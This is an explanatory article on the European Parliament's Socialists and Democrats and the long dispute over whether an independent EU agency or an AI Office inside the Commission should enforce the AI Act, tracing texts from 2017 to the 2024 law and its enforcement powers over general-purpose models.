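# The Socialists and Democrats on enforcing the EU AI Act: an independent agency or an AI Office inside the Commission

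## The first calls for a European AI agency and the Commission's 2021 proposal

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, puts duties on the makers and users of systems in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing, and sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which companies build into many products, including chatbots. For several years, EU politicians disagreed about whether national authorities, a new independent EU body, or the European Commission, the EU's executive, should enforce the rules. The Socialists and Democrats, the centre-left group in the European Parliament, asked for a European AI agency in 2020. Under the final law, national authorities instead supervise most AI systems, and the Commission supervises general-purpose models through an AI Office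 inside its digital department.

### How the EU makes a law, and what an agency is

Members of the European Parliament sit by political family, not by country. The Socialists and Democrats, or S&D Group, bring together social democratic and labour parties from across the EU. In 2020 they were the second-largest group, with about a fifth of the seats, so they could not pass anything alone. Their members could still shape a text as rapporteurs, the members whom committees pick to draft their position on a file and steer it to a vote. On the AI agency, the group's position, its rapporteur's draft and the text Parliament finally adopted all differed.

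With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The proposal then goes to Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Both can amend it, and it becomes law once they agree on the same text, usually after a closed negotiation with the Commission known as a trilogue. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, and everything it adopted on AI agencies before April 2021 was a request of this kind.

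The Commission works through departments called directorates-general. A department has no legal personality, meaning it cannot hold rights and duties, sign contracts or go to court in its own name, so its actions are legally the Commission's. The commissioners appoint its director-general, and the commissioner in charge of the policy directs its work. Its posts and running costs come out of the Commission's budget, so the Commission can move staff in or out as priorities change. A member of Parliament who dislikes what a department does can question the commissioner. As a last resort, Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that is too drastic for a dispute over one office.

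EU law gives each EU agency legal personality and a list of tasks. National governments usually hold one seat each on the agency's management board, and the Commission holds a few. The board appoints the executive director and adopts the work programme, and the founding law normally forbids the director to take instructions from any government or other body. The agency has its own staff plan and its own line in the EU budget, though Parliament and the Council set the amount each year. Parliament also votes on the agency's accounts each year and can call the director to a hearing.

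An EU agency can be independent of the Commission without having power over companies. The European Medicines Agency assesses new medicines, but the Commission grants the licence. ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, mostly advises and supports. The European Securities and Markets Authority, by contrast, supervises credit rating agencies directly and can fine them. The EU's Court of Justice has also held since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958 that an institution cannot hand wide policy discretion to an outside body. In 2014, however, the Court let the securities authority keep a power to ban short selling because the legislators had set precise conditions for its use. "An AI agency" could therefore mean anything from a pool of experts to a regulator that can fine companies, and the early proposals were closer to a pool of experts.

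### The robotics report of 2017 and the ethics report of 2020

The idea of a European AI agency entered the European Parliament's texts through the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, drafted for the Legal Affairs Committee. Much of the report concerned who should pay when an autonomous machine causes damage. Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 with the call for an agency still in it.

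In its 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider designating a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, which would provide technical, ethical and regulatory expertise to EU and national public authorities. Parliament wanted the agency to have a proper budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts, who would monitor robotics across sectors, identify standards for best practice and recommend regulation where they saw a need. It also asked the Commission to consider whether the agency should keep an EU register of advanced robots. None of these tasks would have allowed the agency to inspect a manufacturer, order a product off the market or impose a fine. The request was also tentative. When Parliament asked for annual reports on robotics, it mentioned the agency with the proviso "if created".

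Published counts of the vote conflict. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) reports 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the summary in Parliament's procedure file, *Civil law rules on robotics*, reports 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The majority was comfortable on either count, but the vote was not binding. The Commission could refuse as long as it gave reasons, as EU Reporter noted. The Commission never proposed such an agency.

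Three years later, the Legal Affairs Committee assigned a report on the ethics of AI to another member of the group, the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco. His draft of spring 2020 proposed an agency with a more specific role. High-risk technologies would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the rules before it goes into use. According to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* (2020), the agency would set common criteria for these assessments, and national bodies would carry them out. The agency would also work with national authorities on a European certificate of ethical compliance.

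When the committee discussed the draft on 12 May 2020, Agence Europe reported, four groups questioned the agency: the centre-right European People's Party, the liberal Renew Europe, the European Conservatives and Reformists, and the far-right Identity and Democracy. Together they far outnumbered its supporters. García del Blanco answered that he was ready to revise his text, but not for budgetary reasons. He said the only good reason to drop the agency would be that it had "no added value".

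Amendments from late May show how the agency was dropped from the text. Axel Voss, a German member of the European People's Party, moved to strike the recital in which Parliament "continues to call" for a European agency. His amendment is listed in *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)* on Parltrack, a public database of parliamentary records. A second amendment on Parltrack kept the recital but changed it to say that the idea of entrusting the task to an existing European body "should be assessed". Another, also on Parltrack, replaced the agency with the Commission in the certification scheme.

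In the committee's final text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the rewritten recital no longer calls for an agency. It says that coordination by the Commission "and any/or relevant institutions, bodies, offices and agencies" that the EU might designate "should be assessed". The report uses similar wording wherever it deals with coordination. Members named existing bodies that could help, such as ENISA, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Ombudsman. They also suggested a centre of expertise, and left it to the Commission to find the best way to organise coordination. The report gave supervision to an authority in each member state, which would judge whether a technology was high-risk, check its compliance, issue the certificates and take the first complaints.

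The committee adopted the report on 1 October 2020 with 20 votes in favour, none against and 4 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*. The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, 2020). Its paragraphs on supervision and coordination match the committee's, so the proposed agency had already been dropped before the committee vote. The size of the majorities suggests that García del Blanco gained broad support in exchange. Parliament was no longer asking for a new body, though the phrase "that may be designated" still allowed for one.

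On the day of the committee vote, he still favoured an agency. In the S&D Group's statement that day, *With binding standards on ethics, we can make AI safer*, he called for more coordination between national supervisors, the Commission and any other existing or future EU bodies, and said an agency would be "the best way to efficiently guarantee that coordination".

### The group's priorities paper of November 2020

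The group put the same view in writing a few weeks after the plenary vote. Parliament had set up a special committee to study AI and propose a roadmap, and the group published its aims for the committee in *Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. The paper gives the agency one bullet point in several pages, under the heading on ethics, fundamental rights and legal safeguards. The group believed in the "added value" of a European Agency on Artificial Intelligence, which was the test García del Blanco had set in May. The agency would coordinate the European approach to AI and have binding guidelines for putting ethical principles into practice. The group wanted this to avoid a fragmented market and ensure legal certainty.

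Both reasons address a real problem. If 27 national authorities apply the same principles, they will interpret words such as "fair" or "transparent" differently, and a product that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another. Binding guidelines would reduce these differences and let developers know in advance what the authorities expect. But the Commission could also provide this common interpretation at EU level. The group did not argue in the paper that the Commission was too political, too close to industry or too short of expertise to do the work.

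The group also did not say whether the agency could demand documents, open investigations or impose fines. It gave no budget or staff numbers, and it did not explain how the agency would relate to national authorities or whether it could overrule them.

The group had addressed these subjects. It wanted "competent authorities" to keep dangerous systems off the market and to have access to training data and statistical models. It also wanted institutional control with "possibilities for redress and sanctions", and it asked for European certificates of ethical compliance. It did not assign these tasks to the agency in any of these passages, and it did not say whether the competent authorities would be national or European.

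The group also did not say whom the "binding" guidelines would bind. In García del Blanco's report, binding guidelines would tell national supervisors how to carry out assessments, while guidance for developers and users would be non-binding. Guidelines that bind supervisors are a tool of coordination, but those that bind companies come close to legislation, and an agency with full discretion to write them would run into the *Meroni* limit. On the more modest reading, the group wanted a coordinator that could settle differences among national authorities, which would have more power than Delvaux's pool of experts but much less than a regulator.

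### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Commission had much the same worry as the group. In the proposal's second recital, it warned that differing national rules might fragment the internal market and reduce legal certainty for companies (reproduced in European Parliament, 2023). It proposed one set of obligations for the whole EU, but not a single body to enforce them.

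Under the proposal, member states would enforce the rules. Each would designate national authorities, including a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that already checks toys or machinery. These authorities could obtain documentation and data, test whether a system met the rules, order corrections and take the system off the market. Member states would also set fines, within ceilings in the regulation that reached €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. If one country restricted a system and another objected, the Commission would decide whether the restriction was justified.

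At EU level, Article 56 of the proposal set up a European Artificial Intelligence Board to advise and assist the Commission, help national authorities cooperate and promote consistent application of the law. Under Article 57, its members would be the heads of the national supervisory authorities, or officials of similar rank, and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Commission would chair the Board, convene its meetings, prepare the agenda and provide staff support, and the Board would need the Commission's consent to adopt its rules of procedure. Under Article 58, the Board would collect and share expertise, contribute to uniform administrative practice, and issue opinions and recommendations on matters such as technical standards and guidance. It could not investigate or fine anyone, and its opinions would not bind companies or national authorities.

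The proposed AI Board was much weaker than the European Data Protection Board, which the EU had created a few years earlier under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Data Protection Board has legal personality and elects its own chair. When national authorities disagree over a cross-border case, it can make a decision that binds them, and the Commission attends its meetings without a vote. The proposed AI Board had none of these features. The power to make binding decisions would have given the Socialists and Democrats much of what they had wanted from an agency.

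The Commission's proposal for national supervisors coordinated by the Commission matched one of the arrangements that 559 members of Parliament had endorsed six months earlier. The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, so the question of who should supervise a handful of very large developers, most of them outside the EU, did not yet arise.

The S&D Group responded on the day of the proposal with *No Big Brother in Europe!*, in which four of its members called the proposal a good start and demanded a law at least as groundbreaking as the GDPR. Ismail Ertug, the vice-president in charge of digital policy, criticised the lack of bans on facial recognition and harmful military uses. Christel Schaldemose wanted more protection for consumers. Tiemo Wölken was pleased that the Commission shared most of the group's views on ethics. García del Blanco asked for conformity assessment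 and EU certification before a system could be authorised. This is the closest the statement comes to discussing enforcement, but he did not say who should certify systems.

None of the four mentioned an agency, the AI Board or the choice of national authorities as enforcers. A press statement written within hours of a long legal text's publication is weak evidence of the group's priorities, and facial recognition was easier to put in a headline. The omission is still notable, because García del Blanco had called an agency the best solution only half a year earlier, and the group had compared the proposal with the GDPR without mentioning how much weaker the AI Board was than its GDPR counterpart. In April 2021 the group was not yet publicly making demands about who should enforce the law.

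## Parliament's plan for an independent AI Office, 2022 to 2023

Parliament gave the AI Act to two committees, and each picked a rapporteur. The Internal Market Committee chose Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Socialists and Democrats, and the Civil Liberties Committee chose Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew. The two co-rapporteurs signed the drafts together, so the drafts don't show what Benifei or his group would have written alone.

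### The drafts of 2022

The first draft, which the European Parliament (2022) issued on 20 April, did not propose an agency. Benifei and Tudorache explained that it contained the points on which they "could easily agree", so Benifei may already have wanted more. They kept the AI Board from the Commission's proposal but reduced the Commission's control over it. National authorities would have one vote per country, elect the chair from among themselves and adopt the rules of procedure without asking the Commission. The Board would still lack legal personality and rely on the Commission for administrative and analytical support. If national authorities seriously disagreed over a cross-border case, the Board would send them a non-binding recommendation within three months, a process the co-rapporteurs called "arbitration".

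Benifei and Tudorache changed the Commission's role much more. Under a new chapter, the Commission could take a case away from national authorities if an AI system broke the rules on a wide scale or put at least 45 million people at risk. It could also step in if authorities in two or more countries had failed to act on a suspected infringement. It could then demand documents, inspect premises unannounced, test datasets and algorithms, ban the system and fine the company. Benifei and Tudorache took the model from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission supervises the largest platforms. They wanted to avoid "enforcement problems that have been observed in other governance setups". They did not name any, but the GDPR fits the description. The Irish authority leads the cases against many of the largest technology companies, and other authorities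 had complained that it was too slow.

A year and a half after the S&D group called for an agency, one of its members co-signed a draft that made the Commission the enforcer in the biggest cases.

The Legal Affairs Committee went further on the Board's status. Axel Voss, the centre-right member who had tried to strike the call for an agency from the 2020 ethics report, led its work. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) called for the Board to be "an independent body with its own legal personality", with a secretariat and skilled staff. The Commission and a delegate of the member states would chair it jointly. When national authorities could not settle a serious disagreement, the Board would issue a binding decision within three months, a power the EU's data protection board already had. It would also monitor the providers of general-purpose AI systems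 and meet them regularly. Three years after the law began to apply, the Commission would have to assess whether an EU agency could do the job better.

The committee adopted the opinion on 5 September 2022 by 17 votes to 1. All three Socialists and Democrats who took part, René Repasi, Tiemo Wölken and Lara Wolters, voted in favour, but the vote was on the whole opinion, so it does not show what they thought of the Board. It also does not prove that Voss had changed his mind about an agency, since he needed a majority and members on both sides could accept a review in three years' time.

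The co-rapporteurs had not yet settled on a body in autumn 2022. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2022), a compromise draft of 21 October, still used "Board/Office" in many places. It kept the Commission's power to fine companies but halved the top fine for obstructing the Commission's investigations, from 2% to 1% of turnover. The article on future reviews did not mention an agency.

By the end of the year Benifei and Tudorache had chosen an office. The Brussels news outlet Euractiv, in a report that PYMNTS reposted, described it as "a little short of a new EU agency". It would be independent but accountable to Parliament and the Council, and it would give national authorities training and technical expertise. If authorities disagreed severely, it would have three months to issue a binding decision on "enforcement competencies", meaning who should handle the case. The Legal Affairs Committee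 had wanted the Board to settle the underlying disagreement. Choosing who handles a case is a smaller power, but it is useful when two authorities both claim the case or neither wants it.

### The cut of February 2023

The proposed AI Office soon lost this power. After a long negotiating session on 15 February 2023, the co-rapporteurs circulated new compromises on 24 February. Bertuzzi (2023), in *AI Act*, reported for Euractiv that they had "significantly downsized" the Office, "possibly to address the concerns about the lack of resources". He had the drafts but cited no negotiator on the reason. His explanation is plausible, because a body with fewer duties needs fewer staff, and Euractiv had earlier reported that conservative members had opposed an AI agency in the past for budgetary reasons.

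Under the new compromise, the Commission would decide when national authorities disagreed about a system that broke the rules. The Office would support joint investigations and keep the final word only where a system complied with the AI Act but still posed a severe risk. Bertuzzi called this an inconsistency that probably resulted from the political negotiations.

Benifei had a reason to accept a smaller Office. Shortly before the committee vote of 11 May, he stressed that Parliament needed "a strong and clear mandate" for its talks with the governments (Agence Europe, *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*). He could not get a large majority without members who disliked the cost of a new body. But his remark concerned the whole law, and he did not say that he had traded the Office's powers for those members' votes.

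### The text of 14 June 2023

Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in its procedure file, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The majority included many members from outside the Socialists and Democrats, and the vote covered the whole law, including the much more contested limits on facial recognition. The result therefore gives little indication of how many members cared about an independent office.

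The European Parliament's amendments replaced the Commission's proposed AI Board with a European Artificial Intelligence Office, an "independent body of the Union" with legal personality and a seat in Brussels. A management board would run it, with one voting representative from each country's supervisory authority. The Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the cybersecurity agency ENISA and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency would have non-voting seats. The Commission would therefore have less control than it has at most EU agencies, where it does vote. The board would elect its own chair, adopt the budget, and appoint and dismiss the executive director.

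The director would manage the secretariat and could not take instructions from any government or other body. The director would have to attend hearings and report on the work if Parliament or the Council asked. The Office would be accountable to both institutions, and the EU's rules on public access to documents would apply to it. An advisory forum of companies, civil society groups, trade unions, employers and academics would meet at least four times a year. Parliament wanted the forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, but also gave Europe's three main standards organisations permanent membership.

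Parliament gave the Office nineteen tasks. Many were advisory, such as issuing opinions on technical standards, recommending changes to the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and publishing a yearly report on how the law was working. The Commission would write the official guidelines on the law and only have to consult the Office. The Office would mediate serious disagreements between authorities but could not impose a solution.

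The Office would coordinate joint investigations, but it could not open a case or inspect a company itself. The powers to investigate would stay with the national authorities. A national authority could ask its counterparts to investigate together if an infringement had "a Union dimension", a term that EU consumer law uses for harm across at least two-thirds of the member states. It could also do so if a system was likely to affect at least 45 million people in more than one country.

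The newest tasks concerned foundation models, Parliament's term for what the final law calls general-purpose AI models. The Office would monitor them and hold regular talks with their developers about compliance. It would set guidelines on how much training counts as a "large training run", keep a record of known runs, and report every year on the development and spread of foundation models. It would also work with benchmarking authorities to develop ways to measure the models. The Office could have noticed a problem through this work before most national authorities did, but it would have had to pass the case to one of them.

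The Office could not fine anyone. National authorities would fine companies up to €40 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and up to €10 million or 2% for breaching the rules on foundation models. The Office would receive a yearly report on these fines and help write guidelines on penalties. The text also no longer included the chapter that let the Commission take over cases and impose fines. By June 2023, Parliament wanted a more independent EU body than the co-rapporteurs had proposed in April 2022, but weaker enforcement at EU level.

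Parliament seems to have expected that this might not be enough. In recital 76, part of the law's explanatory preamble, it wrote that if the Office could not ensure consistent application and efficient cross-border enforcement, "the creation of an AI agency should be considered". The Office already had the usual features of an EU agency, so Parliament presumably meant a body with more power over companies. The recital's wording closely follows one that the Legal Affairs Committee had adopted nine months earlier.

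A recital creates no duty by itself, but Parliament also put two reviews into Article 84. Two years after the law began to apply, the Commission would have to evaluate whether the Office had enough powers, and whether to "upgrade" it and increase its resources. After five years, the Commission would report on enforcement in general and, where appropriate, propose an amendment on "the need for an Union agency". Parliament left these judgements to the Commission, which had designed the much weaker AI Board.

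### One independent authority in each country

The Office would have no enforcement powers, so the plan depended on the national authorities. The Commission had allowed each country to split the work among several authorities if it had organisational reasons. In Article 59, Parliament demanded that each country have a single supervisory authority within three months of the law's entry into force. Companies and the public would have one point of contact, and each country would have one representative on the Office's board. However, existing regulators would keep the lead on products that already had their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and data protection authorities would supervise police use of AI.

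Parliament also required these authorities to be independent. The Commission had asked them to be objective and impartial, and Parliament added that their members could not "seek nor take instructions from any body". This also affected the Office, because its management board would consist of national regulators. If a minister could tell them how to vote, the Office would be independent of the Commission but not of national governments.

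Parliament added a cooperation procedure for cross-border cases in Article 59a. In April 2022 the co-rapporteurs had given the lead to the authority in the country where the company was based, much as the GDPR does. The final version gave it to the authority in the country "where the infringement took place". This made it harder for a company to choose a lenient regulator by moving its headquarters. But it created a new problem, because one system can break the rules in several countries at once, and the article has no rule for choosing among them. The authorities would have to seek a consensus.

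### A hiring system sold in two countries

Suppose a company sells employers in Spain and Austria software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the software must meet requirements, including on the quality of its training data. The Spanish authority finds that the software marks down women because the company trained it on past hiring decisions. The Austrian authority examines the same software and finds no breach.

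Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the Spanish authority would order the company to correct the software within a reasonable period. If the company did nothing, the authority could ban the software in Spain and would notify the Commission and the other countries. Austria would have three months to object. The Commission would then consult Spain and the company, and decide within nine months of the notification whether the ban was justified. If it was, every country would have to take the software off its market; otherwise, Spain would have to lift the ban. The AI Board would have no formal part in the decision.

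Under Parliament's text, the company would have at most fifteen working days to correct the software. The Spanish authority would notify the AI Office, which could mediate between the two authorities while they sought consensus. The case would not qualify for a joint investigation, since it involves only two countries and far fewer than 45 million people. If Spain imposed a ban and Austria objected, the Commission would decide, as under the 2021 proposal, but Article 66 would give it three months instead of nine.

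That deadline looks like a drafting mistake. Austria's three months to object and the Commission's three months to decide both start from the same Spanish notification, so an objection on the last day would leave the Commission no time to decide. The negotiators had shortened the procedure without changing when it starts.

The result would change if the Spanish authority found that the software met every requirement but still posed a serious risk to applicants' rights. Under Article 67, the AI Office "shall decide" whether Spain's measures were justified. Read literally, the text let the Office overrule a national authority only when the company had broken no rule. It therefore kept the split that Bertuzzi had called inconsistent in February, in which the Commission decided on systems that broke the rules and the Office on risky systems that did not. The article also seems to contradict itself,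 because in the next paragraph the Commission communicates "its decision" to the authorities.

### The arguments over a separate body

The co-rapporteurs made their main argument in the April 2022 draft, where they warned that "differentiated enforcement" would fragment the single market. The Legal Affairs Committee gave the same reason for its stronger Board. In the example, applicants in Austria would have less protection than applicants in Spain for as long as the dispute lasted. Uneven enforcement is an argument for some EU-level authority, but the Commission could be that authority, and Benifei and Tudorache had relied on it themselves in their first draft. A permanent office could bring the national authorities together to mediate earlier than the Commission, which under the 2021 procedure would settle a dispute only after one country had restricted a product and another had objected.

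Parliament also wanted the Office to support a pool of experts that all authorities could use, because few people know how to test a large AI model and 27 national authorities would have to compete for them with each other and with AI companies. This is a good argument for sharing staff, but sharing staff does not require an independent body. Bertuzzi reported that the governments had already put such a pool into the Council's text, without Parliament's Office, and that the idea came from data protection.

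Only the argument from independence requires a body outside the Commission. Parliament said in recital 76 that the Office "should act in full independence", but did not explain there what was wrong with the Commission. The usual concern is that the Commission also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the countries where the largest developers are based, so a commissioner may have reasons to be lenient with a company. A supporter of the Commission could reply that an office run by national regulators also has a conflict of interest, because they would be overseeing the body that is supposed to correct their inconsistencies. Parliament's demand for independent national authorities addresses the concern about governments, but not this conflict of interest.

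Of the objections to an agency, cost had the clearest political support. Conservative members had raised it, and Ibán García del Blanco had rejected their argument in 2020. In 2023 the co-rapporteurs responded with a smaller Office and a later review of its resources. That may have won votes, but although Parliament asked that the Office be "adequately funded and staffed", the articles that set it up list nineteen tasks without any budget or staff numbers.

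A new body also needs time to hire a director, recruit staff and set up its procedures before it can do much. Tudorache told Agence Europe that the law would need one to two years to become fully effective anyway, and that this period would "serve to prepare the Office". His estimate was reasonable for a body that mostly advises and coordinates, but a real regulator would probably have needed longer. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which Parliament and the Council founded in 2024, will not start supervising financial firms directly until 2028.

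The legal objection comes from the *Meroni* limit on giving discretion to outside bodies. The limit barely applied to the Office proposed in June 2023, because its opinions, mediation and coordination were not binding. The exception was Article 67, under which the Office would have had to judge whether a lawful product still posed too great a risk to "public interest protection", a very open standard. The limit would have mattered more for the agency that Parliament kept open as an option. Supporters could cite the Court's 2014 short-selling judgment, but Parliament would then have had to write similarly precise conditions for foundation models, which the Commission had left out of its proposal only two years earlier.

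## The negotiations with governments and the law of 2024

The governments agreed their position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six months before Parliament. Their position included neither an agency nor an independent office. In its press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Council said it had simplified the rules on market surveillance and wanted the AI Board to have "greater autonomy". National authorities would still enforce the law. Each country would have one representative on the Board, one of the representatives would chair it, and the Commission would attend without a vote. Like Benifei and Tudorache in their first draft, the governments reduced the Commission's control over the Board, but they kept the Board advisory.

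The Council adopted this position only six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its text covered general-purpose AI only lightly. Some of the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose systems, and the Commission would work out the details in a later act. In June 2023, Parliament added separate duties for the developers of foundation models.

Including such duties in the final law would change the question of enforcement. A national authority can test a hiring tool or a lift sold in its country, but a large AI model reaches all 27 EU countries at once, often from a developer outside the EU. National authorities would have to either repeat the same work 27 times or, as under the GDPR, let one country lead.

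### The presidency's note of November 2023

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the governments. It gave its answer in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note it sent to the governments' ambassadors on 28 November. It needed a new mandate for the fifth trilogue on 6 December.

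The note proposed duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". A model would fall into this stricter class if, for example, its training took more than 10^26 calculations (the final law lowered this to 10^25) or at least 10,000 business users in the EU had access to it. The presidency described the obligations as "very limited". It had reason to reassure the governments, because France, Germany and Italy had argued that month for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models.

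The presidency argued that if the governments accepted these duties, they would also need a "more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". An AI Office, advised by scientists, would enforce the rules on models. National authorities would continue to supervise AI systems and would still coordinate through the AI Board. The presidency expected the AI Office to be the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models.

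The office would be "hosted within the Commission", and the only reason the presidency gave was that this would ensure "the most effective use of resources". The draft recital attached to the note is more specific and mentions the staff who already enforce other EU laws and the EU's shared supercomputers. The Commission had also been enforcing the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms since that summer. These are good reasons to expect an office in the Commission to start work sooner and cost less than a new agency. But the presidency did not discuss whether the office should be independent of the Commission, which was the main difference between its plan and Parliament's.

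The presidency also rejected Parliament's demand for a single authority in each country. It wanted to keep the Council's text, which required each government to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority (which approves the private bodies that certify products). As a possible concession, it asked the ambassadors whether they would accept one market surveillance authority as a single point of contact for the EU.

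Much was still undecided eight days before the trilogue. The draft set the maximum fine for model developers at "[X]%" of turnover, and in many places it gave powers to the "[Commission/AI Office]", seemingly because the drafters had not chosen between the two.

### The deal and the Commission's decision

The political agreement that negotiators reached on 8 December 2023 followed the presidency's plan. On 24 January 2024, the European Commission decided to set up the office without waiting for the law. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) made the office part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's digital department. The office follows the department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. The French finance ministry has described it as a service, not an agency.

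The decision gave the office no separate budget. Its officials would be digital department staff who already worked on AI or were moved to the office, "in the light of budgetary constraints". Money for other staff and for operations would come from the Digital Europe Programme, an existing EU fund. The office could therefore open quickly, but it would have to compete with the department's other priorities for staff.

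The Commission also gave the office two kinds of work that may conflict. The office was to investigate possible infringements and help prepare the Commission's decisions on them, but also to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness. The usual worry about the Commission's double role therefore applies inside the office too, although officials who work with developers every day may understand the models better. The decision that assigned these tasks contains no rule separating them.

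Parliament approved the agreed law on 13 March 2024, three weeks after the decision took effect. Members voted on a single compromise amendment that replaced the whole text. According to the Council of the EU's note on the vote (2024), nobody tabled any other amendment, so the Socialists and Democrats did not try to restore the independent office at that stage. This is only weak evidence that they were content with the result, because any successful amendment would have reopened the deal with the governments a few months before the European elections.

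The Council's note credits Parliament's draft report to Benifei and Tudorache but records no comment from either on the concession. The presidency's note does not explain Parliament's side of the bargain either. Plausibly, Parliament's negotiators gave binding rules for general-purpose models, and real powers to enforce them, priority over the legal form of the office. Neither document shows that they made this trade, or whether Benifei considered the outcome a defeat. The Council approved the law on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online.

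### The bodies in the final law

The AI Act mentions the AI Office many times but does not create it. Article 3(47), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* page, defines the AI Office as "the Commission's function" of helping to implement and supervise the law, and says that references to the office mean the Commission. Article 64 has only two sentences, which require the Commission to develop the EU's expertise in AI through the office and member states to facilitate the office's tasks. The law has no articles on a director, management board, staff or independence for the office.

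Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models to the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission". So the Commission could probably merge the office with another unit or move it to another department without amending the law. The Commission would keep all the enforcement powers, because they already belong to it.

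The AI Board has one representative per country, and a national representative chairs it. The Commission's AI Office attends without a vote, but it convenes the meetings, prepares the agenda and provides the secretariat. According to a recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, a law firm's copy of the governance articles, the representatives can be "any persons belonging to public entities". A government can therefore send a ministry official instead of a regulator, whereas Parliament had wanted the national supervisory authorities themselves to run its proposed AI Office. The Board gives advice and opinions but cannot bind the Commission, a national authority or a company.

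The law also provides for two advisory bodies, an advisory forum and a scientific panel. The forum brings together companies, civil society and academics. The Commission appoints its members, a power the presidency's draft had given to the Board. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the cybersecurity agency ENISA have permanent seats in the forum, but not the observer seats on the Board that the presidency's draft had given them. The Commission also selects the experts on the scientific panel, who must be independent of AI developers. They advise the AI Office and can warn it about dangerous models. National authorities can also call on them, but may have to pay a fee.

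Article 70 lets each government divide the work among several authorities, as the Council had wanted, but requires it to name one of its market surveillance authorities as the single point of contact. National authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias", but the article omits Parliament's sentence forbidding their members to take instructions. The negotiators applied the same ban to the experts on the scientific panel but chose not to extend it to regulators in general. The law is stricter about AI in policing, border control and the courts, where the supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions, including freedom from instructions.

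### How the Commission can act against a model's developer

In the final text from the Council of the EU, only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. If the scientific panel suspects, for example, that a new model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks across the EU, it sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The office informs the AI Board and can begin an informal dialogue with the developer. The Commission can then demand the model's technical documents and any other information it needs.

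If the documents are not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting the Board. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can also offer its own measures, and the Commission can make them binding and then close the case.

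The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, withholding information or access, or ignoring a requested measure. It must first share its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to the European Commission, developers had to comply from August 2025, but its enforcement powers did not start until 2 August 2026.

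The office also supervises some AI systems. If the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, such as a chatbot, the office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over that system. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that an amendment of July 2026 extended this role.

The law's reason for this centralisation is similar to the presidency's. Recital 162, in the copy by SpringLex (2024), cites "centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level". This explains why 27 authorities should not each supervise the same models, but it would justify an independent EU agency just as well as an AI Office inside the Commission.

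### The hiring software under the final law

Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the Spanish authority in the earlier example would give the company at most fifteen working days to correct its software, as in Parliament's text. If Spain then banned the software and Austria objected, the Commission would have to decide within six months of Spain's notification. This deadline fixes the flaw in Parliament's version, because the Commission would still have three months to decide even if Austria objected on the last possible day.

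The Commission would have to consult Spain and the company, but not the AI Board. The scientific panel could help the AI Office with the technical questions. No article provides for mediation between Spain and Austria, a task Parliament had assigned to its proposed AI Office. The two authorities could still discuss the case in the Board, but the Board would have no formal part in the decision.

The Commission, rather than the AI Office that Parliament had proposed, would also decide disputes over software that complied with the law but still posed a serious risk.

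A joint investigation would be easier to start than under Parliament's thresholds, which excluded a case in two countries. Article 74 allows a joint investigation if a category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in at least two countries. The Commission can propose the investigation and take part in it. But Austria could decline to join, and it might see little reason to assign inspectors because it had found no breach.

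The answer also depends on how the company built the software. If the company had used its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the software and might take the case from the start. If it had used another developer's model, the Spanish authority could ask the AI Office for information it needed but could not get itself, and the Office would have to provide whatever it considered relevant within 30 days.

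### Parliament's text and the law compared

| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
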